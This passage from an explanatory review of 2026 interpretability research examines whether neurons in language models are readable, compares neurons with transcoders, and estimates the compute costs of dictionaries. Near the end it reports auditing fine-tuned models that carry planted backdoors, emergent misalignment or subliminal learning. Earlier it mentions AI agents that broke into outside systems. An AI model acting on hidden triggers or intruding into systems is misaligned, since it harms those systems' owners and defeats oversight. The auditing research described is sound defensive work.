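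In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, however, only rare features shared directions. Curves are very common in photographs, so the theory doesn't clearly predict that an early layer would mix them with unrelated features. The same test on a late layer would tell us more. The dense layer that Korznikov and colleagues trained on text did mix unrelated concepts, but it had to reproduce another layer's output, so it couldn't use coarser concepts instead, as Cammarata's network did.

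### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization". As a neuron learns, it grows offshoots from what it already detects, and these can grow offshoots of their own. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

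In 雷峰网's illustration, a vision neuron's responses could start with yellow rapeseed flowers, extend to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually include broccoli.

A person with some imagination can connect almost any two things in four or five steps, so finding such a chain in a finished neuron is weak evidence. A better test is to follow the neuron through training and see whether the intermediate steps came first. Cammarata did this and reports that the pattern held everywhere, even for the least readable neurons in the retrained InceptionV1, which were expanding to respond to related concepts.

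If that is right, researchers can guess a neuron's other triggers, which they couldn't do if the mixture were arbitrary. But they would still need other neurons or the surrounding text to tell whether the "iy" neuron had fired on a spelling or on a plan to build a shelf. Cammarata is more interested in why things share a neuron than in how many do.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

The figure that most news reports repeated comes from a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B. It counts poles rather than neurons. In models like this one, each neuron has two reading vectors, a gate $g$ and an "up" vector $u$. If $r$ is the residual stream, the neuron's activation is

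$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot r)\,(u \cdot r), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose $g \cdot r$ is 3, so the first factor is 2.86. If $u \cdot r$ is 2, the activation is 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times its writing vector to the residual stream. If $u \cdot r$ is −2, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron subtracts the same amount. The two signs, called poles, push the model in opposite directions and may occur on quite different texts.

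Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. The results were similar in other models, up to Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

Counting by pole is reasonable because a neuron's positive and negative activations do different things, but it gives a more favorable result than counting by neuron. A neuron that activates positively on shipwrecks and negatively on tax law has two poles with one main function each, even though the neuron as a whole responds to two unrelated topics. If 90% of poles had one main function and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one main function in 81% of neurons.

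The figures also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron's strongest activations are about the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones include other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A researcher will therefore find one function if they count only the strong activations, and several related ones if they count them all. Researchers commonly set the cutoff in one of two ways, which could produce very different samples. Taking the top 1% of activations in a million tokens always gives 10,000 examples, whereas taking every activation above half the neuron's maximum might give 50.

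Some neurons appeared to have extra functions because of limits in the researchers' tools. The *Titanic* neuron often fired just before the word "boat", but the software missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples were small and included only strong activations. Cammarata doesn't want people to rely on a single score, but kept a rough number in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

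In 2023, OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The same year, researchers at Anthropic scored neurons in a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0. DeepTech深科技 points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't comparable, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress. They come from different models, tools and definitions. OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons in GPT-2 and tested how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activations. The *Titanic* neuron could easily fail that test because its activations are weak, yet still count as having one main job in the audit.

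雷峰网 also reports a comparison in which features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) responded to a several times broader range of inputs than the original neurons did, and suggests that the supposedly untangled features may be artifacts. That suggestion goes too far, because the breadth of an SAE's features depends on the size of its dictionary, and features split as the dictionary grows.

### Agents that study neurons

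In the 2023 project, GPT-4 mostly summarized examples researchers gave it. Goodfire's agents do more of a human researcher's work. They look at a neuron's activations, propose an explanation, check it against the neuron's connections, design new experiments and search for counterexamples. They also examined as many as 100,000 attribution graphs.

To test a description, the team gave it to a second agent that had no access to the neuron. This agent wrote new text that should activate the neuron and similar text that should not. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, 76% of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts, according to DeepTech深科技. These percentages cover only the descriptions that the team could evaluate properly.

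The near misses make this a fairly demanding test. If a *Titanic* neuron were described only as responding to "ships", many texts written to fit that description would fail to activate it, and if the description were too narrow, some near misses would activate the neuron. Still, about a quarter of the texts that should have activated a neuron didn't.

### Which activations the model needs

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and one shared expert runs on every token.

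The team first tested how many activations the model needs. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the others to zero. Removing 92.2% of the activations in this way raised the loss by 2.9%. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% rise would typically reduce a probability of 50% to about 47%.

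Goodfire found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Weak activations are the hardest to describe, but if they hardly affect the output, researchers lose little by leaving them unexplained.

An average can hide damage to particular abilities, though. Tigges and colleagues also discuss restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which both factors in the formula are negative. These are usually small, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a rule that keeps only the strongest activations will tend to delete them, even though some apparently matter more than their size suggests.

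The 7.8% that the team kept also excludes the shared expert, which they didn't prune. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons with the shared expert included. That fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 832 of 4,608 is 18%. When the group ranked all the neurons together, they had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

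Goodfire tested one model, so inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of ordinary dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if a person could understand each neuron, nobody could follow 286,000 of them to explain one token.

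Routing may also account for some of the neurons' apparent cleanness. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm had almost the same effect, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

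### Grouping a neuron's activations into modes

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different functions a neuron has. They sorted the texts that activate it by circuit rather than by topic, because two texts that look unrelated may activate it for the same reason, as the cats and cars did.

They did this by finding a subcircuit for each activation, made up of the upstream neurons that drive it and the downstream neurons that use its output. They then clustered similar subcircuits, and each cluster is a mode of the neuron. For example, one neuron in the paper responds to Colorado but also has a rare tornado mode. If neurons for Denver and the Rocky Mountains drove the Colorado activations, and neurons for storms and wind drove the tornado ones, the clustering would find two modes even if the activations were equally strong.

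Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose causal effect far outweighed the rest. When a neuron had more than one important mode, it had only a few, and the team could describe them. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The number of modes depends partly on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one, much as the number of jobs in the Qwen3-32B audit depended on a threshold. Rare modes are a more serious problem. A mode that appears once in 10 million tokens will be missing from most samples and will hardly affect the average loss, but it might be what a safety researcher is looking for.

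### What the descriptions can predict

In the third part of the paper, agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways. In the simplest test, detection, a judge model read a description and decided whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

The test with random text is fairly easy because hardly any random passage mentions Colorado, so a judge with the vaguer description "American states" would also do well. The test with near misses better measures whether a description is precise. 95% accuracy would also not be enough for monitoring a rare event. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. It would raise about 50 false alarms for every passage it flagged correctly.

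Simulation is harder, because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The team removed the neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put the simulated activations in its place. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that could be undone, the simulation would undo about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

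This is better evidence than detection that the descriptions capture what the model uses, since a description could pick out the right passages and still get the important tokens wrong. But the test covers only one neuron at a time. If descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, small errors in one layer would change the inputs to the next, and we don't know how much of its ability the model would keep. OpenAI came closer to measuring this when it tested its GPT-4 dictionary, which made the model much weaker.

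The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. An agent would struggle to do this using a description that only captured an accidental pattern in the corpus. But this doesn't show that a description is complete, because an agent could write a passage about Colorado that strongly activates a neuron without discovering that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

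### Praise and objections

The essay drew excited attention well outside the field. Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". Part of its appeal was the hope that developers could find out why AI agents had broken into outside systems and prevent further break-ins.

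Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier, *Media Monitor* reports. Goodfire published its measurements three weeks later. They do more to support the hunch than to show that it makes those problems easier. Arora and colleagues had also anticipated the basic result by finding that neurons give circuits as sparse as SAE features do.

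Jacob Hilton, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, said the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be about right, because they measure different things. A person could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still not know how the model combines them to write a legal brief or find a bug.

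Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

Cammarata has conceded some of this, saying that people have taken the claims too far and that the findings are not a full solution. It is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, but they could matter a great deal. In the small network that learned modular addition, a neuron that responds to part of the circle has a clear function, but studying such neurons one at a time would not reveal that the network adds angles.

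Neurons could also be free of superposition while the vectors passed between layers are not. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this in typical transformers, because the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and superposition in the neurons as well would produce too much interference. If so, a researcher could read what each neuron does but would still need another method, perhaps a dictionary, to read the vectors passed between layers.

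The most direct objection to Goodfire's measurements is that neurons may look simple because the researchers studied them on ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to warn people about behavior they haven't seen before, so explanations need to hold up in new situations and be more informative than reading the prompt. The worry has some precedent in a 2021 finding that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset, which Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

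testingthewaters asks what was in Goodfire's dataset and proposes five kinds of text to try:

- puzzles with random rules that the model has to work out from the prompt
- gibberish
- odd tokens or sequences known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasize in training
- jailbreaks and malicious requests

Nobody from Goodfire has replied under the post. The company's agents did test neurons on new text, but they wrote it to fit their existing descriptions of the neurons, so it was unlikely to reveal a function that those descriptions had missed.

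## Tests of single neurons by other researchers

Goodfire took its detailed measurements on one model, so it matters whether other groups get similar results. Arora and colleagues had already traced circuits directly through MLP neurons in January 2026, and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. Two larger projects came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, through which Anthropic supports safety research. In October, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski compared neurons with trained dictionaries in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, and in November, Shone and Dunlap published two posts on neurons. These projects are outside checks on Goodfire's claims, but they aren't independent of each other.

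### What a neuron writes

Researchers have usually judged a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what it adds to the residual stream, which is always some multiple of the same writing vector, even though the neuron may activate on many kinds of text. They read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a vector makes the model more likely to output.

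One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer open model. It activates on a prompt about a password cracker and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". The password cracker is called John the Ripper, and tradition names John as the author of the Gospel. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by those two texts, and an automated description based on when it activates doesn't mention John.

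This neuron's strong activations are negative, so it subtracts its writing vector $w$. A researcher therefore has to apply the lens to $-w$ to find "John". Applying it to $w$ would give the words that the neuron makes less likely.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This supports Goodfire's view that neurons are cleaner than most researchers thought, but Shone and Dunlap used a different standard. The "John" neuron meets theirs because it writes one concept, however unrelated its triggers are. Goodfire might well find two modes if it sorted the neuron's activations by the upstream neurons that drive them. This matters in practice because a developer who used the neuron to detect password cracking would get false alarms from people studying the Bible.

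By inneratom-ai's count, Gemma 3 27B needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, so even a 1% rate would mean nearly 2,900 mixed contributions per token.

The figure also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, attribute some of its errors to averaging over many token positions with equal weight, which lets a few very noisy positions corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each cluster and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. Noise of this kind could make a clean writing vector look mixed. The lens could also make a mixed vector look clean, because it can miss a second concept that has no one-word name. As a partial safeguard, Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off.

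### Outputs at other layers, and facts spread over many neurons

Researchers also gave up on neurons because models seem to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer. If so, a researcher couldn't compare the output of a neuron in layer 10 with that of one in layer 28. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

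This is a little surprising, because the Jacobian lens needs a separate matrix for each layer to correct for such changes. The two findings are compatible if the directions that neurons write to change only slightly over most of the network. A researcher could then compare neurons' vectors to look for neurons in different layers that write the same concept. This would help trace circuits in which one feature recurs over several layers.

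The third problem was that a researcher usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Shone and Dunlap confirmed this, but found that the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. For the Danube prompt, these might be neurons for European rivers, Romania and large bodies of water, each of which makes "Sea" somewhat more likely. A person could still work out from these neurons how the model recalled the fact, even though no single neuron would store it.

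"Related" is a loose standard, though, because hundreds of concepts have something to do with the Danube. A stricter test would be to predict which of those neurons the model doesn't need, or which wrong answer it will give when some of them are turned off.

### Neurons against transcoders

None of this shows that neurons are better units than the features of a trained dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski directly tested whether they are, using public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

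To make the comparison fair, they first made the neurons sparse. They counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, kept the strongest few dozen in each layer for every token, and set the rest to zero. The result works like a small transcoder whose features are already in the model. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons and so 20,480 units, while Gemma Scope's transcoder for the same layer has about 262,000 features.

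A transcoder feature has one reading vector, whereas a neuron in these models has two, the gate $g$ and the up vector $u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed that strong activations nevertheless depend mainly on one direction. When the gate is well above zero, the activation is approximately $(g \cdot r)(u \cdot r)$, where $r$ is the residual stream. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to $r$ raises the activation fastest, is

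$$\nabla_r a \approx (u \cdot r)\,g + (g \cdot r)\,u$$

If both factors are about 3, this is roughly $3(u + g)$. If the gate factor is 3 and the other is −3, it is $3(u - g)$. So the neuron responds to $u + g$ when its activation is positive and to $u - g$ when it is negative, and researchers can compare each vector with a transcoder's reading vectors.

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did worse than transcoders at reconstructing a layer's output and preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. On Gemma 3 4B, the sparse neurons reconstructed the output less accurately than always guessing the average would have. They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the sparse neurons' output. With this correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although their reconstruction error was still higher.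 Part of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct evidently has little effect on the model's predictions.

For Gemma 3 4B, the correction has only about 6.6 million parameters per layer, compared with about 1.3 billion for the transcoder. But the correction was trained to preserve the model's predictions, and the transcoders got no extra training of this kind. This difference may explain some of the neurons' advantage.

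Neurons also did better than transcoder features on the 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had used to test sparse autoencoders. The probe could use only the most promising unit for each task. On Gemma 3 4B, the neuron scored higher on 70 tasks and the transcoder feature on 18, and they tied on 25. Neurons had the higher average in all nine pairings of a model with a dictionary, even though the transcoders usually had many more units to choose from. The margins were modest. On Gemma 3 4B, the average AUROC was 0.877 for neurons and 0.849 for the transcoder, and the gap narrowed when the probe could use 16 units.

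Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at recognizing specific word pairs, such as "social security". The researchers tested 1,500 pairs, chose the best unit for each, and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. The text contained the pair for 75.6% of the Gemma Scope features and for none of the neurons. Yet the neurons scored quite well at detecting these pairs, so a high detection score doesn't prove that a unit represents the concept.

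A transcoder's score on this test depends heavily on how it was trained. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had similar detection scores, but the one trained with the Matryoshka method matched the word pair 21.7% of the time and the other 2.6%. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons per layer, matched it 20.1% of the time. Larger models of this type may therefore have some of the specific units that researchers now train dictionaries to find.

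Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how readable the units were. They showed a language model ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which of the two a further passage activated. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the passages were those with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the passages came from the whole range of activations. This fits Goodfire's finding that strong activations are the easiest to describe.

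In attribution graphs, the Gemma Scope transcoders also explained more of the computation than neurons did at practical levels of sparsity, but the TopK transcoders in the comparison had no such advantage.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

While comparing attribution graphs, Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that the two methods often selected nearly the same units. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its reading and writing vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with those of the same neuron. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so matches this close can't be chance.

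For the Gemma 3 models, two-thirds of the way through the network, the overlap was:

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features make up a much larger share of activations than of features because they activate over ten times as often as other features, on average. Their share of features rises with model size partly because larger models have more neurons, while the dictionaries all have the same number of features. In Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up between 38% and 65% of activations at this depth. The early layers of Gemma 3 4B had almost no neuron features, so the overlap is mostly in the second half of the network.

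The copies aren't exact. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically activated only about a third as often as the neuron it matched. A transcoder may therefore make a neuron easier to interpret by leaving out its weaker and more mixed activations. A researcher can do much the same without training anything, by discarding activations below a threshold.

The features that don't match neurons could still be the most valuable part of a transcoder, if they represent something that can't be seen in the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by training pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counting the features that appeared in both. If a feature disappears when someone repeats the training, it is hard to argue that it belongs to the model. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, compared with 22,000 in those with a million.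 Making the transcoder 32 times as large thus produced only about 2.2 times as many stable features, and nearly half of the stable features in the largest one matched neurons.

They also tested whether the transcoder's output responds to small changes in the input in the same way as each layer's output. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and the other features scored about 0.05. In TopK transcoders, many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions.

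When training started from the neurons' own reading directions, the share of features that read from roughly the same direction as some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. As with sparse autoencoders, training can therefore produce very different dictionaries that reconstruct the layer about equally well.

The evidence against the remaining features is weaker for JumpReLU transcoders, the type in Gemma Scope. Most of their active features moved away from their starting directions, and many features recurred between runs without matching a neuron. Nobody has yet explained what those recurring features represent.

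Transcoders can also separate the meanings of neurons that really are polysemantic. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each responded to several things, and no neuron for red alone. The transcoder combined two to four neurons at a time into features specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only one such prompt closely, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that neurons make dictionaries unnecessary.

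### Detecting, steering and auditing with neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in open models on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, much as Smith and colleagues had tested sparse autoencoders. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons for each task, using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the words the Jacobian lens gave for their outputs. The method therefore needed no labeled examples or further training.

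The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A classifier is therefore usually the better choice for a developer who has a few thousand labeled prompts. Neurons could be useful earlier, such as when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples of it.

The neurons did better at steering, where adding their output vectors changed a model's behavior about as well as trained steering methods did. This makes sense if a neuron is thought of as a steering vector that the model applies only in certain contexts, as Shone and Dunlap suggest. Steering with the neuron applies that vector regardless of context. The "John" neuron might be a poor detector of hacking tools, but adding its output could still work well for making a model say "John".

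Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behavior in fine-tuned models. Researchers had deliberately given these models three kinds of problem:

- backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when it sees a certain trigger
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly much more widely
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs

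Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so a description of the original neuron can still help explain the changed one. Some of their auditing methods work from the weights, so an auditor looking for a backdoor doesn't have to guess its trigger. Working from the weights also partly addresses the objection that studying neurons on ordinary text won't reveal unfamiliar behavior.

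The comparison requires the model from before the problem arose. Developers usually have that earlier model if the behavior came from fine-tuning, but not if the behavior developed gradually during the original training. Deliberately planted behavior may also be easier to find than behavior that develops by accident, as Nanda said of a similar test with the Jacobian lens.

Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model unlearn hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

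### Computations that no single neuron explains

Researchers can understand some computations only by looking at many neurons together. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, whose activations repeat at regular intervals as the numbers increase. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that matched these neurons. Removing those features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. The two methods therefore pointed to the same parts of the network. But researchers still have to work out how the 28 neurons together produce an answer, because a description such as "activates on every tenth sum" doesn't explain that.

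Addition is a favorable case because the group of neurons is small and its pattern is regular. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no method for understanding loose combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons. They studied only strong activations on single tokens, so their tests would miss a concept that the model represents with many weak activations or spreads over a phrase. Based on informal investigations, they suspect that such patterns may be just as readable.

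Neurons also exist only in the MLP layers. The "John" neuron can respond to the fourth Gospel only if attention heads have brought that information to the token where the model answers. Neither a description of the neuron nor a transcoder can explain why the heads did so.

The two methods may compare differently on larger models. The main comparison covered only dense models, mostly on English text, and Shabalin and Piotrowski note that most leading open models now use a mixture of experts. They advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons. Mixture-of-experts models have so many neurons that this rules out transcoders in practice. The researchers also found early signs that concepts may share neurons within an expert, so neurons may not be enough there either. inneratom-ai plans a separate study that will label neurons to test Cammarata's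 90% estimate.

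## What the methods cost and how the cost grows with the model

Researchers can label every neuron in a large model without training a dictionary, but they still have to run the agents that write the labels. It isn't obvious that this takes fewer resources than training one, partly because the eight projects described so far measured their resource use in different units.

| Case | What researchers train | What they run | Cost | What the cost grows with | What they can learn |
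|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 | A dictionary for one layer | The subject model and the encoder | 40 billion tokens for 16 million latents (GPT-4) | Latents × tokens | Which features are active at that layer |
| Gemma Scope | Over 2,000 dictionaries | The same, at every layer | At least $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and 20 pebibytes | Latents × width × tokens × places covered | Which features are active at each layer |
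| Attribution graphs | A cross-layer transcoder | About one backward pass per node | Estimates of 210 H100-hours (Gemma 2 2B) and 3,844 (9B) | The square of the number of layers | Some of the steps behind one answer |
| Sparse weights | A new model | The new model | 100 to 1,000 times a comparable dense model | The ability the model should have | Whole circuits in a weak model |
| Natural language autoencoders | Two copies of the subject | About 500 tokens of text per activation | 576 H100-hours for one layer of Gemma 3 27B | The subject's size and the tokens explained | A fallible description of one activation |
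| Jacobian lens | Nothing, but they calculate one matrix per layer | One or two matrix products per reading | About 8 H200-hours for a 397-billion-parameter model | The subject's size × width × sequences | Words the model is inclined to say |
| Goodfire's neuron studies | Nothing | Agents that describe and test neurons | 5 cents to $1 per neuron (illustrative, explained below) | The number of neurons | What single neurons do |
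| Comparison of neurons and transcoders | Transcoders to compare with neurons | Probes, attribution graphs and judge models | 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours | Layers × settings tried | When neurons can replace trained features |

The methods in the table that need the least compute mostly show what a model represents. The methods that show how it gets from one step to the next need much more compute or work only on weak models. Circuit tracing on neurons may be an exception, because Arora and colleagues needed only the model's gradients for it, not a dictionary.

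### Where the compute and storage go

To train dictionaries, a team also has to run the subject model and usually store its activations. Suppose a team studies Qwen3-32B, which has 32.8 billion parameters, 64 layers and a 5,120-dimensional residual stream. It trains dictionaries at three places in every layer, 192 in total, using a billion tokens for each. Each dictionary has 262,144 latents, the larger standard size in Gemma Scope 2.

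At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, running the model over this text takes

$$2 \times 32.8 \times 10^9 \times 10^9 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

One H100 at 40% of its peak speed would need about 46 hours. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count, meaning those that process a given token.

A dictionary with $N$ latents and a width of $d$ has $2Nd$ parameters, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Each training step involves six matrix products of the same size: one to encode the activation, one to decode it and four to calculate gradients. Each product takes $2Nd$ FLOP per token, for a total of $12Nd$, or 6 FLOP per dictionary parameter. Here each dictionary has about 2.7 billion parameters, so the 192 dictionaries take

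$$6 \times 2.68 \times 10^9 \times 192 \times 10^9 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is 47 times as much as running the model, or about 2,150 H100-hours.

Gao and colleagues reduced the compute needed by skipping inactive latents. The encoding step has to include every latent, because its output determines which ones are active. The other five products can leave out the inactive ones, which could in theory cut the total compute almost sixfold, to about 360 H100-hours in the example. The largest dictionaries also need careful engineering. Gao's team split their 16-million-latent dictionary into 512 parts, and a simple program could have been ten times slower at that size.

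Skipping calculations doesn't save a proportional amount of time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes a transcoder in which each feature belongs to one neuron and can be active only when that neuron is among the strongest. In principle, this could make processing the features up to 160 times faster than with a standard encoder, but the actual speedup was only about twofold because the chip still had to fetch the parameters of each feature it used from memory.

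Storage depends on the width of the activations, the number of tokens and the number of places. At 2 bytes per number, the example needs

$$5{,}120 \times 2 \times 10^9 \times 192 \approx 2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

or about 2 petabytes. The team could avoid storing anything by training all 192 dictionaries at once while the model runs, but that takes a lot of chips. Training them one at a time without stored activations would mean running the model 192 times. Even if each run stopped at the layer it needed, that would take about 4,400 H100-hours, twice as long as training the dictionaries. For the largest models, recording the activations is a substantial engineering job in itself, and Goodfire published a post in February 2026 on how to do it for a model with a trillion parameters.

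### What makes each cost grow

Dictionaries stay roughly the same size relative to the subject model as it gets wider or deeper, if the number of latents is a fixed multiple $c$ of the model's width $d$. Each dictionary then has $2cd^2$ parameters, and the parameter count of an ordinary transformer layer is also roughly proportional to $d^2$. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Group-SAE* that a dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.07 billion parameters when $c$ is 32. Dictionaries for all 32 layers would have 34 billion, over four times as many as the model. The ratio would be about the same for a much larger model of similar proportions.

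The ratio rises if researchers look for rarer concepts. Finding concepts a tenth as common would take 45 to 100 times as much compute per layer, based on the trends from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

Mixture-of-experts models take little compute to run for their size but have many neurons. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 40 layers, each with 256 experts of 512 neurons plus a shared expert of the same size. That is about 5.3 million neurons, more than three times as many as Qwen3-32B has, although the two models have similar numbers of parameters. Only about 3 billion parameters are active for each token, so running the model takes less than a tenth as much compute per token. But each token goes to only eight of the 256 experts, so each expert processes one token in 32 on average. Researchers would need about 32 times as much text to observe these experts' neurons as often as those in Qwen3-32B, and processing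 that text would take more compute in total.

Transcoders for these models would have to be very large. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least four features per neuron, which for this model would mean about 526,000 features per layer. Over 40 layers, the transcoders would have about 86 billion parameters, roughly two and a half times as many as the model.

Running the model takes more compute per token as the text gets longer, because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out this work. Qwen3-32B has 64 attention heads per layer, each working with vectors of 128 numbers. Scoring an earlier token and gathering information from it takes 4 FLOP for each of those numbers, or about 2.1 million FLOP across all heads and all 64 layers. By about the 31,000th token, attention takes as much compute as the rest of the model.

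Dictionary researchers have mostly avoided this computation by training on short passages. Gao's team used passages of 64 tokens, Shabalin and Piotrowski used 128, and Ghilardi's team used 1,024. Gao's team found that activations later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, and suspected that these activations contain more features. A dictionary for AI agents' transcripts, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens, may therefore need more latents as well as longer training passages.

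Attribution graphs grow even faster with text length, because every feature can connect to features at all later tokens. At 235 active features per token, a 10,000-token transcript could have up to 2.8 trillion connections, about a million times the maximum for a ten-token prompt.

### Sharing and reusing dictionaries

Neighboring layers often represent similar information, so one dictionary might serve several of them. Let $A$ be the compute needed to run the subject model, $T$ the compute needed to train one dictionary, $L$ the number of layers and $G$ the number of groups of neighboring layers. Training one dictionary per group instead of one per layer reduces the total compute from $A + LT$ to $A + GT$.

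Ghilardi and colleagues tested this on three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured the angles between layers' activations, grouped the most similar layers, and trained one dictionary per group on activations drawn at random from that group's layers. They used a billion activations to train each dictionary, whether it covered one layer or several.

For the largest model, replacing 16 dictionaries with six cut the compute by 54%, from $12.5 \times 10^{18}$ to $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. The reduction was 53% for the middle model and 43% for the smallest. The reported totals work out to about 5 FLOP per dictionary parameter per token, close to the 6 in the calculation above.

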